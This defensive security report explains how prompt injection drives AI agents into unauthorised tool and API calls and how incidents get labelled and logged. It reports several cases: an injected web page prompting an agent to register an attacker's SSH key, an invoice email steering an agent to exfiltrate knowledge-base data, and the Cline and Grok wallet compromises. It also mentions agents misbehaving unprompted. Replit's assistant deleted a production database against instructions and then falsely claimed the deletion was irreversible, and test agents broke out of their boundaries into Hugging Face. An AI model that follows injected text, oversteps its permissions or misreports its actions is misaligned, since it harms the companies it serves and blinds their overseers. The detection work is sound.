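# Detecting Prompt-Injected Tool and API Misuse by AI Agents, and How Runtime Tools Label It

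## How an injected instruction becomes an unauthorised API call

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop: it chooses an action, reads the result and continues until the task is done. Companies use agents to answer mail, process invoices, sort bug reports and write code. An agent acts on anything outside the model through tool calls, which are structured requests, with a name and arguments, to run a function or call an API (an interface that lets one program request data or actions from another). Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that neither its operator nor its user authorised. An agent that reads such text may make a tool call nobody at the company asked for. That call will usually carry a valid credential and be correctly formed, so a detector has to distinguish it from legitimate calls that look much the same.

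Runtime tools are security products that watch or block an agent's actions while it runs. Other products scan the agent's configuration beforehand. An alert, which some vendors call a finding, is one detection reported by a runtime tool. Security teams group related alerts into an incident and handle it as a single case, so one hostile email might produce four alerts and one incident.

### The agent loop

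Suppose a user asks an agent to download a software release from a company's website and upload it to a GitHub repository. The request enters the model's context, which is all the text the model works from at that moment. The model writes a tool call to fetch the release page. Ordinary software around the model executes the call and adds the page's text to the context. The model then uses the enlarged context to write its next call, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer instead.

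*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this task to show how the loop goes wrong. A malicious instruction on the release page causes the agent to register an attacker's SSH key, a credential that would let the attacker into the account, and later to clear its own working memory, all while it carries on with the upload. The paper represents the user's task as a sequence of calls, I = ⟨u₁, u₂, …, uₙ⟩, and the execution under attack as E = ⟨u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₙ, aₘ⟩, where the *a* calls depart from what the user wanted and together form the attack chain.

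In their example, the agent makes a chain of four calls that register the key, read received email, verify the GitHub account and clear the memory. The email and memory calls take no parameters, so no argument connects them to the web page or to each other. The model connects them by using each tool result to choose the next call. An agent has to use results this way to do useful work, but this also lets an injection in one result influence later calls.

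### Direct and indirect injection

An injection is direct if the attacker types it into the prompt, and indirect if the attacker hides it in content the agent reads, such as a web page, document or email. An indirect injection requires no access to the AI system. In the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction.

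The older problem is SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input such as a web form. Developers can fix it properly with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the data so that the database engine never executes the data. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes a similar problem in telephone networks, which once carried commands and voices on the same channel, so callers could control the switch by whistling into the phone. In the 1980s a new standard prevented this by moving the commands to a separate channel.

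A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved web page as one stream of tokens (the word fragments it processes), and predicts the next token from everything so far. Developers mark each part to show whether it came from the user, a tool or the model itself. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much those markers affect the model's internal processing. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. When they then marked real user messages as tool output, the classifier still rated the text as 76–88% likely to be the user's, because the models' internal representation of the source depended on the style of the text.

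Attacks succeeded more often when the model was more likely to mistake the injected command for user text. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the attack success rate (the share of attempts after which the agent carries out the attacker's goal) rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest. The probing covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may represent the same text differently. In a separate experiment by Ye and colleagues, a plain fake user command on a web page succeeded 0–2% of the time against every model but one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. They think the models had probably learned to recognise common attacks, a defence that an attacker can get past by rephrasing.

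Even a clean separation between instructions and data may not be enough, according to two papers. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow of information appears legitimate, and that tightening the rules in response will block flows that really are legitimate. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found attacks that plant false data without any instruction and cause coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's code. A more ordinary example would be an invoice with a false account number for a real supplier. It contains no command, so it falls outside the definition of prompt injection, but it may still cause the agent to make a harmful tool call.

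### The invoice agent

In January 2026 Microsoft published a scenario about a finance agent at Contoso, a fictional company. The agent runs whenever a message arrives in the company's invoice mailbox. It uses a connector to the customer database to create or update a record with the payment details, and an email tool to reply with a confirmation. It answers questions about payment terms and refunds from a finance policy file in its knowledge base. Its instructions limit it to invoice data and basic finance questions, but the orchestrator, which plans its work, can combine the connector, email tool and knowledge base freely in response to each message.

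An outside attacker sends an email that looks like an invoice but contains hidden instructions. They direct the agent to search its knowledge base for sensitive information unrelated to the invoice and send the results to the attacker's mailbox. The injection point, the step at which hostile text enters the agent's context, is the trigger itself, so the instructions are already in the context when the model makes its first decision. The orchestrator may mistake them for a valid request and add a knowledge search to its plan, followed by an email containing the results. Microsoft says its Defender product blocks the search before it runs. Without such a check, the agent would go on to send the email.

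The records of such an attack would look routine. The knowledge base would log a query from an agent that is allowed to query it. The mail system would log a message from the agent's account to an outside address, as it does for every invoice the agent handles. If the attacker wants the results sent to the address the invoice came from, even the recipient would look normal. Only the subject of the search and the contents of the email would be unusual, and permission checks don't examine either.

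The invoice agent also has the three properties that the researcher Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, which summarises a 2026 report by the security project OWASP, explains that one injected prompt can turn any agent with all three into a means of stealing data. Contoso has a sound business reason for each property. For example, the agent could hardly handle invoices without reading outside mail.

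Attackers have begun to send emails roughly like this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes an example from the security company Barracuda, in which an invoice email contained hidden text instructing the AI that summarised the inbox to add a fake priority action. The action was to change a supplier's payment details. The attack targeted the employee who would read the summary and wire the money. It didn't require the AI to make an unwanted tool call, so a detector that examined only tool calls would have had nothing to flag.

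### Two meanings of "unauthorised"

Security engineers have long called a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority a confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case. A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user asked it to save debugging output and named the billing file in that directory as the output file, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to change those records, but the system allowed the write because it checked the compiler's permissions instead of the user's.

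Agents repeat this pattern. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) issued joint guidance on agents with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. TechInformed reports that the guidance includes a confused-deputy scenario. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that engineers could repair the compiler, but with a model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. To judge the possible damage, he suggests assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

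An API call can be unauthorised in two ways. Access control may forbid it because the person or program behind it has no permission for the resource. Or the permission may exist, but nothing the user asked for requires using it this way. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example that involves only an access-control failure. An employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access to show all salaries, and the agent shows them. No injection took place, and the agent did what the user asked. The company can prevent this by checking the employee's permissions instead of the agent's.

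That remedy does much less against an injection. In another of Microsoft's scenarios, an insider who can edit one shared document plants instructions in it. An agent that opens files under the signed-in user's identity then processes the document. The instructions trick it into reading a sensitive file that the insider cannot open, and it tries to email the contents to an outside domain. If the signed-in user may read that file, checks of the user's and the agent's permissions both pass. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The checks miss the insider, the only person involved who lacks permission, because the insider never appears as the caller.

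An unauthorised call is harder to trace when several agents are involved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case similar to Contoso's, in which a user authorises an agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the read-only limit. The payment tool receives a valid credential and executes the transaction. The service at the end of the chain can identify the program that called it, but cannot determine that a sentence in an email caused the call.

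Access control sometimes blocks injected calls, when the hostile text asks for a tool or file that the agent may not use. These refusals are worth logging because David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so a series of failed calls may reveal an attack early. An agent can also make calls outside its task without being attacked. Help Net Security cites an example from the OWASP report. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database after being told to change nothing, and no attacker was involved.

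### Documented cases

Most well-known examples of prompt injection against agents are still research demonstrations, and no large company has yet suffered a widely known disaster from it, according to a sponsored article in SC Media, a security trade publication. Attackers are trying it outside research, though, and a few cases have gone beyond attempts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint both found malicious instructions for AI agents on public web pages, though neither saw signs of a sophisticated campaign.

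The best documented case involves Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. In December 2025, Cline set up an agent to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that any GitHub user could file, and let it run shell commands. An attacker could therefore write an issue title that made the agent run their code. The agent had narrow permissions on GitHub, but its workflow shared a cache with the one that published Cline's nightly releases, and an attacker could use that cache to reach the publishing credentials. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline removed the workflow on 9 February, within half an hour of Khan disclosing the flaw publicly, but then deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that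 also installed OpenClaw, a separate and legitimate AI agent. That version stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

An injection probably started the attack, but nobody has shown that it did. Rizwan describes the flaw and the misused token without stating that the attacker got the token by injection. In *Clinejection*, Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, reports signs that someone had tampered with the cache around the start of February. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent "the most obvious path" but concedes that the first way in is unclear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses only the wording "reportedly exploited". If the likely account is right, the injected tool call was only the first step. The attacker published the release with a stolen token and no longer needed the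 agent, so a runtime tool watching the agent could have caught the opening commands but would have missed the rest.

In the second case, in May 2026, an attacker sent a message in Morse code to Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. Grok and a trading agent called Bankrbot then transferred 3 billion DRB cryptocurrency tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, out of a wallet linked to Grok. Those figures come from a machine-written summary, the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), and the AI Incident Database lists press reports of the same event. This was a direct injection, since the attacker wrote the prompt. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that nobody had compromised a private key, the secret that controls a wallet. The agents had the power to spend, so a public post could trigger the transfer.

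The OECD's monitor classes the event as an "AI Incident" because an AI system's malfunction led to a real loss of property. A security team uses "incident" more loosely and would open one even for an attempt its tools had blocked.

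## Deciding when an incident counts as AI-specific

Calling an incident "AI-specific" can help a security team decide what to shut off, what to clean up and who should do the work, but only if people agree on what the phrase means. They use it in at least three senses. It can mean that an AI agent performed the action, that a prompt injection caused the action, or that the event matches an entry in a published catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The attack on Contoso's invoice agent is AI-specific in all three senses. Many other events are AI-specific in only one or two, and the right response depends on which ones apply.

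### What each label means

An actor label means that an AI agent performed the action. To apply it, a team has to match the call in the API's log to a tool call in the agent's record. This is easier if the agent has its own identity. In Microsoft's scenario of the insider and the shared document, the agent opens files under the signed-in user's identity, so the file store would log the user as the reader. Only the agent's record would show that the agent chose the file. A team that knows an agent acted can suspend it, revoke its credential or remove the permission it used, and has less reason to treat the user as a suspect.

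A cause label means a prompt injection caused the action, and it takes more evidence. The team has to find the hostile text, establish that it entered the context before the call, and show that the text led to the call, usually by reconstructing the session. Finding the text and the call in one session isn't enough, since an agent can read an injection, ignore it and then do something harmful for an unrelated reason. The text may also have entered the context long before the call. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE still updates, describes injections that tell an agent to wait for a later event, such as the user's next request. The delay can defeat controls that restrict an agent's tools only during the turn when it reads untrusted text.

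Once the team has confirmed the cause, it can remove the poisoned document or email and identify which other agents read it. It should also check the agent's memory, because an injection can plant instructions there that persist into later sessions, as MITRE notes. Revoking the agent's credential fixes none of this, because the agent could use a new credential to open the same document and follow the same instructions.

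A catalogue label means only that the event fits a published definition, so it is the easiest of the three to apply. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* lists an ATLAS technique number for each AI finding from GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service. GuardDuty reports a direct prompt injection when a filter detects a prompt attack with high confidence, even if the filter is set to report such text without blocking it and no tool call follows. It also raises an alert when an account calls a model in an unusual way, for instance from an unfamiliar network address. This alert also carries an ATLAS number, although AWS suggests that someone may be using compromised credentials. A monthly report could count both alerts as AI-specific even though neither establishes that an agent did anything.

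Catalogue labels are more useful for searching old incidents and comparing them across companies than for guiding the response to a new one. They can help with the response only when the team knows enough about the event to pick the right entry.

### How MITRE and OWASP classify the event

MITRE ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic (the attacker's goal) and technique (the method used to achieve it). In the July 2026 edition, prompt injection is technique AML.T0051, which has direct, indirect and triggered forms. A triggered injection is a planted prompt that takes effect when a user does something or an event occurs, such as an email arriving. Tool misuse has its own technique, AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), in which an adversary uses an agent to call tools, including some the adversary could not reach alone. ATLAS also has techniques for tool calls that send data out (AML.T0086) and tool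 calls that destroy it (AML.T0101).

Because the entries describe steps, a single attack usually matches several. If the Contoso attack succeeded, it would fit at least six:

- The attacker gets a hostile prompt into the company through a public mailbox (AML.T0093).
- The prompt is an indirect injection, since it arrives inside content the agent reads (AML.T0051.001).
- It is also a triggered injection, since the incoming email starts the agent (AML.T0051.002).
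- The agent calls its tools for the attacker (AML.T0053).
- One call collects sensitive text from the knowledge base (AML.T0085).
- Another sends that text to the attacker by email (AML.T0086).

Classification is harder when hostile text reaches the agent in a tool result, because MITRE classifies the text by its origin. If an attacker planted it in a database or document store that the company trusts, the entry is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. If the agent fetched it from the attacker's own website, the event may instead be a Drive-by Compromise, a name borrowed from attacks on web browsers. If a malicious tool wrote the text into its own response, the event is a form of AI Agent Tool Poisoning that MITRE added on 31 July 2026. The words could be identical in all three cases, so a detector that examined only the words couldn't choose the entry. The team also needs to know the origin to decide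 whether to delete a record, block a website or disable a tool.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025) lists risks instead of attack steps, and it has no separate category for prompt injection. The nearest is Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), which Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* summarises as redirecting an agent's goals or plans through injected instructions or poisoned content. Agent Goal Hijack overlaps with Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) whenever a hijacked agent misuses a tool. Injection can also be part of supply-chain attacks (ASI04) or memory and context poisoning (ASI06). According to Help Net Security, OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories.

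It is less clear whether tool misuse requires an attacker. Microsoft includes misuse that results from ambiguous instructions, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* adds excessive privilege as a possible cause. Under either summary, a mistake could qualify even if no attacker was involved. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes misuse through prompt manipulation or control of privileges, which fits an attack better than an accident. Two vendors following the OWASP list could therefore disagree about whether the same call counts as misuse.

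MITRE and OWASP also define prompt injection differently. MITRE's ATLAS attributes it to an adversary. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP's separate, older list for language-model applications, counts any user input that alters the model's behaviour in unintended ways as direct injection, even if the user did this by accident. A buyer comparing two products' injection counts should therefore ask which definition each vendor uses.

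AI catalogues also don't cover all the AI-related techniques. MITRE's general catalogue of attackers' methods, ATT&CK, has begun to include them. Its entry on invisible characters, in a copy published by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, mentions prompt injections hidden in emails and documents. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the October 2026 release of ATT&CK adds AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to the part covering company networks. If "AI-specific" meant only "listed in ATLAS", whether an incident counted could depend on which catalogue the analyst used.

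### Seven hard cases

The table applies the labels to events a security team could plausibly encounter. The actor and cause columns use the definitions above. The catalogue columns list the closest entries and leave out some others that would also fit.

| Event | Actor label | Cause label | Closest MITRE entry | Closest OWASP category | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent reads an injection and ignores it | No | No | Prompt injection, as an attempt | ASI01, as an attempt | Remove the text and check which other agents read it |
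| A runtime tool blocks an injected call | Yes, for the attempt | Yes | Prompt injection; tool invocation | ASI01, ASI02 | Remove the text and look for related calls that went through |
| An agent makes a harmful mistake with no attacker | Yes | No | None | Possibly ASI02 | Undo the damage and narrow the agent's permissions |
| A user gets an agent to fetch data the user may not see | Yes | Only if the user overrode the operator's instructions | Tool invocation; sometimes direct injection | ASI03 | Check the user's permissions on each request |
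| A person uses an agent's stolen credential | No | No, though an injection may have led to the theft | Application access token | ASI03 | Revoke the credential and find the leak |
| A poisoned tool description steers an agent | Yes | Yes | Tool poisoning; prompt injection | ASI04, ASI01 | Disable the poisoned tool wherever it is installed |
| An agent exceeds its scope with no injection | Yes | No | No clear match | ASI10 | Stop the agent and repair its containment |

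A blocked call is more worrying than an ignored injection, though neither harms the company. The blocked call shows that the model followed the hostile text, so the same text might succeed through a tool the security product doesn't check. An ignored injection still deserves attention because somebody put it where an agent would read it, and a different model might follow it.

Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database in 2025, a clear example of a harmful mistake with no attacker. It also fabricated thousands of records and falsely reported that nobody could reverse the deletion, according to Help Net Security. ATLAS has a technique for destroying data through an agent's tools, but it doesn't fit this case because MITRE defines it as something an adversary does. The actor label does fit, and it directs attention to what the assistant had permission to delete. Before a team enters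 "no" under cause, though, it has to check what the agent read. If nobody kept a record of that, the correct entry is "unknown".

Misuse by a user is harder to classify. The employee who asked an agent for everyone's salaries used no injection. If the operator had told the agent never to reveal salaries, and the employee had typed a message that persuaded it to disregard the rule, that message would be a direct injection and the cause label would apply. In both versions, the same data leaks to the same employee, and the most important repair is to have the system check whether the employee has permission to see the database. The cause label adds some information about the model's weakness but changes little else.

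When someone uses an agent's stolen credential, the API's log contains the agent's identity, so a runtime tool that relies on identity alone will mislabel the person's call as the agent's. A call that is missing from the agent's own record or comes from an unfamiliar network address should raise suspicion. The Cline case poses a similar problem, although the stolen token belonged to the publishing process and not to the agent. If an injection did expose the token, the injection should be labeled as the cause of the theft, and the malicious release as a consequence of the theft. Cline would have needed both to revoke the token and to repair the workflow that let an issue title run commands, because doing only one would have left the company open to another attack.

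An attacker can also hide an injection in a less familiar place, the written description that tells the model what a tool does and how to call it. MITRE explains that the agent may not need to call the poisoned tool for the injection to work. If the model reads the descriptions of all its tools together, a sentence in one can change how it uses another. An alert might therefore name a trusted email tool when the injection is in a calendar tool's description. Disabling the email tool would stop the immediate damage but leave the injection in place.

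Attackers can also tamper with a tool's code. MITRE gives the example of an email tool that sends the message the user wanted but silently adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. The model hasn't followed any hostile instruction, so the cause label doesn't apply. An actor label would also mislead, because the agent requested a legitimate email and the tool's code added the recipient. Help Net Security reports a real case in which the publisher of a package called postmark-mcp shipped fifteen clean versions before adding a line that stole data. Installed copies of such a package may keep stealing data even after it is removed from public download sites.

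In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. *When Guardrails Break* (Carignan, 2026) describes this as an escape from the intended testing boundaries and an example of AI agents acting in ways that an organisation did not anticipate. The actor label applies even though there was no hostile document to remove. Hugging Face could treat the event as an intrusion, closing the attackers' access and replacing exposed credentials. OpenAI had to stop the agents and repair the isolation that was supposed to hold them. The closest OWASP category is Rogue Agents (ASI10), which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* applies to compromised or misaligned agents. The ATLAS entries fit awkwardly because they are written for adversaries, and these agents were the subjects of a test.

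### Whether the label should be a separate category

A team could reasonably treat all of these events as ordinary security incidents. The harm is usually familiar, such as stolen data, a deleted database or money sent to the wrong account, and the team can stop further damage before learning why it happened. Carignan, who works for the security company Darktrace, writes, "Intent affects the investigation. It does not change the need to stop the damage." Darktrace has a commercial reason to play down the cause, because it sells products that detect unusual behaviour, but she is probably right about the first hour of an incident.

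In its account of the Replit deletion, summarised by Help Net Security, OWASP says the assistant deleted the database using the same permissions an attacker would exploit through an injection. It concludes that AI safety and AI security can no longer belong to separate teams when agents act on production data.

A separate category could also split one incident into several. At Contoso, an email filter might flag the invoice, a runtime tool might flag the knowledge search, and a data-loss product might flag the outgoing message. If the company routes AI alerts to their own queue, one analyst may delete the email while another investigates the agent and a third handles the leak, without any of them seeing the whole incident.

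Others doubt that new technology changes attacks as much as new names suggest. At MITRE's security conference *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, Brian Donohue of Red Canary argued that attackers have relied on largely the same small set of techniques for years. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used the general ATT&CK catalogue to describe a year of AI-assisted attacks that Anthropic had investigated. The paper shows that such attacks can fit an existing vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence about hijacked agents, where the AI belongs to the victim and the team has to find out what the AI read.

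The main reason to classify incidents by cause is that the cause determines what the company must repair. When an agent sends a confidential file to an outside address, suspending the agent and revoking its credential is sensible whatever the cause, but the repairs that follow differ. If an insider planted instructions in a shared document, the team has to remove the text and the insider's right to edit the document. If the instructions came from a tool's description, the team has to remove the tool, and cleaning up documents won't help. If the agent misunderstood an honest request, there is no hostile text to find, and the company should probably restrict where the agent can send files. If a thief used the agent's credential, changing the agent's instructions won't help. A team that labels all four incidents "data leak" and closes each case after revoking the credential has fixed only the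 stolen-credential case, and only if the thief can't steal the replacement.

Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) offers another argument for naming AI attacks. In the consultancy's experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. This observation isn't a measurement, but it's plausible, since an analyst who has never heard of tool poisoning is unlikely to inspect a tool's description.

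The objections apply mainly to separate queues and teams, and a company can use the labels without either. It can keep "data theft" as the incident type and record the actor, the cause and any catalogue numbers as fields on the same case. All the Contoso alerts would then stay together. The cause field should allow "suspected" and "unknown" as well as "yes" and "no", because evidence often arrives late and some reports are due before it does. Help Net Security lists a four-hour window for reporting major incidents under DORA, the European Union's law on digital resilience in finance, and a 24-hour early warning under NIS2, its wider cybersecurity directive. A team may need longer than that to reconstruct what an agent read.

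Investigators should normally record an alert titled "prompt injection" as "suspected" too. Even for its own injection finding, AWS advises customers to review the prompt and the identity that submitted it, and to consider whether someone has compromised the credentials.

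## Collecting the context a detector needs

When Contoso's invoice agent emails finance data to an outsider, an investigator can change the cause field from "suspected" to "yes" only after ruling out the other explanations, such as a stolen credential or a mistake by the model. Ruling out each one requires specific information about the call, which usually can't be recovered if nobody recorded it at the time.

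### Eight fields and the explanations they rule out

The table lists the fields of a full record, what each would contain in the Contoso attack, and which alternative explanation it helps rule out.

| Field | In the Contoso attack | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity and version | The invoice agent and its release number | A person or another program used the credential, or a new release changed the agent's behaviour |
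| User the agent acts for | None, since an incoming email starts the run | An employee used the agent to get data the employee may not see |
| User's request | The operator's standing instruction to process invoices | Someone with authority asked for the search and the email |
| Content read, and its source | The hostile email, its sender and its time of arrival | The model made a mistake without reading any hostile text |
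| Tool name and arguments | The words of the search; the email's recipient and body | The agent was doing its normal work with the same tools |
| Tool result | The finance text that came back; the mail service's confirmation | The call failed, so no data left the company |
| Permission used | The agent's ordinary rights to search and to send mail | The agent had gained extra rights or borrowed another account's |
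| Session or trace identifier | One identifier on the trigger, the search and the email | The search and the email belong to unrelated runs |

The agent's version matters because an agent's behavior can also change for legitimate reasons, such as when a developer adds a tool and the agent starts making new calls. Rozen (2026), in *How to Detect Prompt Injection in Production AI Agent Workloads*, treats a gradual change that accompanies a new release as probably legitimate and a sudden change without a release as suspicious. Rozen heads ARMO, a company that sells tools for making this comparison. An attack on release day could escape notice, so a new version number can make a call less suspicious without proving it legitimate.

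The record needs separate fields for the operator's instructions, a signed-in user's words and the text of a trigger. Contoso's agent has no user typing to it. An untrusted email starts each run, and the nearest thing to a request is the operator's standing instruction. Some agent software may still pass that email to the model as a user message, in which case the log will list the attacker's text as the user's request. A detector that compares calls with the request would then treat the knowledge search as requested by the user.

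The team needs a copy of the content as the agent read it, because an attacker can change a web page after the attack. It also needs the content's source to know what to clean up. Rozen recommends logging writes to a knowledge base as well as reads. If someone added a document an hour before the agent first retrieved it, the team has something to investigate before the agent has done any harm. According to Rozen, most organisations don't log these writes yet.

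Content also includes the description of every tool the agent can call. In the earlier calendar example, a record with only the email tool's description would omit the hostile text.

A tool result shows whether a call worked, but it may also contain the injection, as the fetched page did in the GitHub upload task. In that task, a log without results would show all the calls in the attack but not the injection that caused them.

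The tracing tool that Yao and colleagues built also needs a record of the reasoning that the model writes before it chooses a call, which the tool uses to link calls that share no data. This reasoning is a useful clue, but the model may leave out what influenced its choice. Their experiments compare tracing methods rather than logs with more or fewer fields, so the results don't show how much each field contributes. A company could measure this on its own agents by replaying recorded attacks through a detector, removing one field at a time and counting how many attacks the detector still flags.

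### The same attack from five places

If Contoso runs the agent on its own Linux server, it could record the attack from the network, the audit logs of the cloud services the agent calls, sensors in the server's operating system, a gateway between the agent and its tools, or hooks inside the agent loop. The hooks give the most context and the network gives the least. These two invented records both describe the email that sends out the finance data.

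| | Bare network record | Full agent record |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:07 | 09:14:07 |
| Caller | The server's network address | Invoice agent, version 2.3 |
| Acting for | Missing | No user; an outside email started the run |
| Task | Missing | Process the invoice and confirm receipt |
| Content read | Missing | The email with hidden instructions, then the search results |
| Action | 48 KB over an encrypted connection | Send an email, with its full text |
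| Destination | The company's mail service | The attacker's mailbox |
| Result | The connection closed normally | The service accepted the message and returned its identifier |
| Permission | Missing | The agent's own right to send mail |
| Run | Missing | An identifier that also appears on the trigger and the search |

A legitimate confirmation email would leave a network record that differs only in size. The destination would be the same because the agent sends all its mail through the company's mail service. Rozen suggests watching for connections to domains an agent has never contacted. That check would catch an agent posting data directly to an attacker's website but would miss this email.

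The five places also differ in the labels they can support:

| Place | Actor label | Cause label |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Weak, and only if the agent has the server to itself | No |
| Cloud audit logs | Suspected, if the agent has its own account | No |
| Operating-system sensors | Usually, if the agent runs as a separate program | Rarely |
| Gateway | Yes, if it can identify the agent | Suspected, if the hostile text came through a tool |
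| Hooks in the agent loop | Yes | Best supported, but the team still has to show that the text led to the call |

Cloud audit logs, such as Amazon's CloudTrail, record which account called which API and when. Depending on the service, they may also contain Contoso's search terms or the message body. Rozen recommends looking for calls that an agent's account makes for the first time, such as a request to assume a more powerful role. Contoso's attacker doesn't need such a call, because both tools are part of the agent's job.

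Many operating-system sensors use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the system. These sensors can log each time a program starts another program, opens a file or connects to an address. An agent that ran an attacker's shell commands, as Cline's agent could, would leave clear signs in these logs. Contoso's agent starts no new program and opens no unusual file, so the sensor would log little more than routine connections. Rozen concedes that eBPF alone cannot establish why an event occurred.

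Newer eBPF tools capture more of the agent's activity. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for software's operating records, makes one that runs without changes to the application. OpenTelemetry (2026) announced the tool's first stable release in October. It can capture encrypted exchanges without decrypting them, including calls to model providers and messages in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. OpenTelemetry warns that the tool cannot always recover application-specific details. At Contoso, those might include which email started the run. The tool also requires high privileges on a Linux machine, so a customer can't install it on a vendor's servers to watch a hosted agent.

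A gateway is a program that tool calls pass through on their way to the tools. Contoso's would record the search terms, the results and the outgoing email, which is enough to show that the agent sent an outsider something unrelated to the invoice. It could also block that email. But it would record only the two harmful calls and not the injection, because the hostile email started the run directly instead of arriving through a tool call. If the agent had fetched the email with a mail-reading tool, the gateway would have logged the hostile text too. A gateway also misses actions that don't pass through it, such as a web request from a shell command.

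Hooks are pieces of code that the agent's software runs at set points in the loop, such as before every tool call. They can record the whole context, including the triggering email and the order in which everything arrived. Because hooks run alongside the agent, an agent that can execute commands may be able to disable them or edit their log. Yao and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot alter the log. To meet that assumption, a company has to send records promptly to a store the agent can't change.

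Hooks also record what the agent asked a tool to do, which may not be what the tool did. In MITRE's example of the tampered email tool, the agent's record would show one recipient and the mail service's log would show two, so a company that kept only the agent's record would miss the extra recipient.

### Which agent acted, and for whom

Agents in production typically run under service accounts, according to Rozen. These accounts belong to programs instead of people, and several programs may share one. If Contoso's invoice agent, its refund agent and a nightly script all use the same account, the mail log will show the same name for all three, so the team can't tell from it whether an agent or the script acted. Revoking the account's credential to stop one of them would also stop the other two.

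A separate account for each agent solves that problem but may hide the user. In the salaries example, the personnel database would log the agent's query but not which employee had asked for it. When an agent borrows the signed-in user's credential, as in Microsoft's shared-document scenario, the log identifies the user but not the agent. A credential that carries both identities can avoid both gaps, provided the service logs them both.

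Even records designed for agents can omit the user's identity. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* gives sample security records that put the agent in the field for the acting user, with the type "AI Agent". The person appears only in a line of reasoning, "User requested customer information", without a name. Another sample records a planning agent handing a task to a second agent. It names both agents and gives a trace identifier, but it includes neither the user nor any limit on the task. In the earlier payment request case, a record like this would show the handoff to the finance agent but not the loss of the read-only limit.

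TinyFish makes a similar criticism of OpenTelemetry's agent fields. The fields identify the software that ran, which a developer needs to fix a fault, but an auditor also wants to know who authorised the agent, under what constraints, and whether it kept to them. A company can record these details in its own fields at every handoff, along with an identifier for the credential that the second agent used. It should never log the credential itself, because anyone who could read the log could then use it.

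### Joining the records

A team usually needs records from several of these places, and has to establish which ones describe the same action. OpenTelemetry calls the record of one operation a span, and the set of spans from one run a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a trace from a coding assistant, with one span for the whole run and smaller spans beneath it for each model call and tool execution. At Contoso, a complete join would work like this:

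1. The invoice email arrives, and the agent's software creates a trace identifier for the run.
2. The software gives each tool call its own identifier and logs it with the trace identifier.
3. It sends the trace identifier along with each request, and the gateway and the tool write it to their logs.
4. The mail service returns an identifier for the message it sent, and the agent's record keeps this as part of the tool result.
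5. An investigator who finds the suspicious message looks up its identifier in the agent's record, and follows the trace back to the search and the original email.

The join fails wherever a system drops the identifier. OpenTelemetry's conventions describe how to carry a trace across an MCP connection, but Wang (2026) cautions in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that not every MCP implementation follows them. A cloud service may also assign its own number to a request and have nowhere to store the customer's. The message identifier from step 4 could then be the only link between the mail log and the agent's record, and a log that omits tool results won't contain it.

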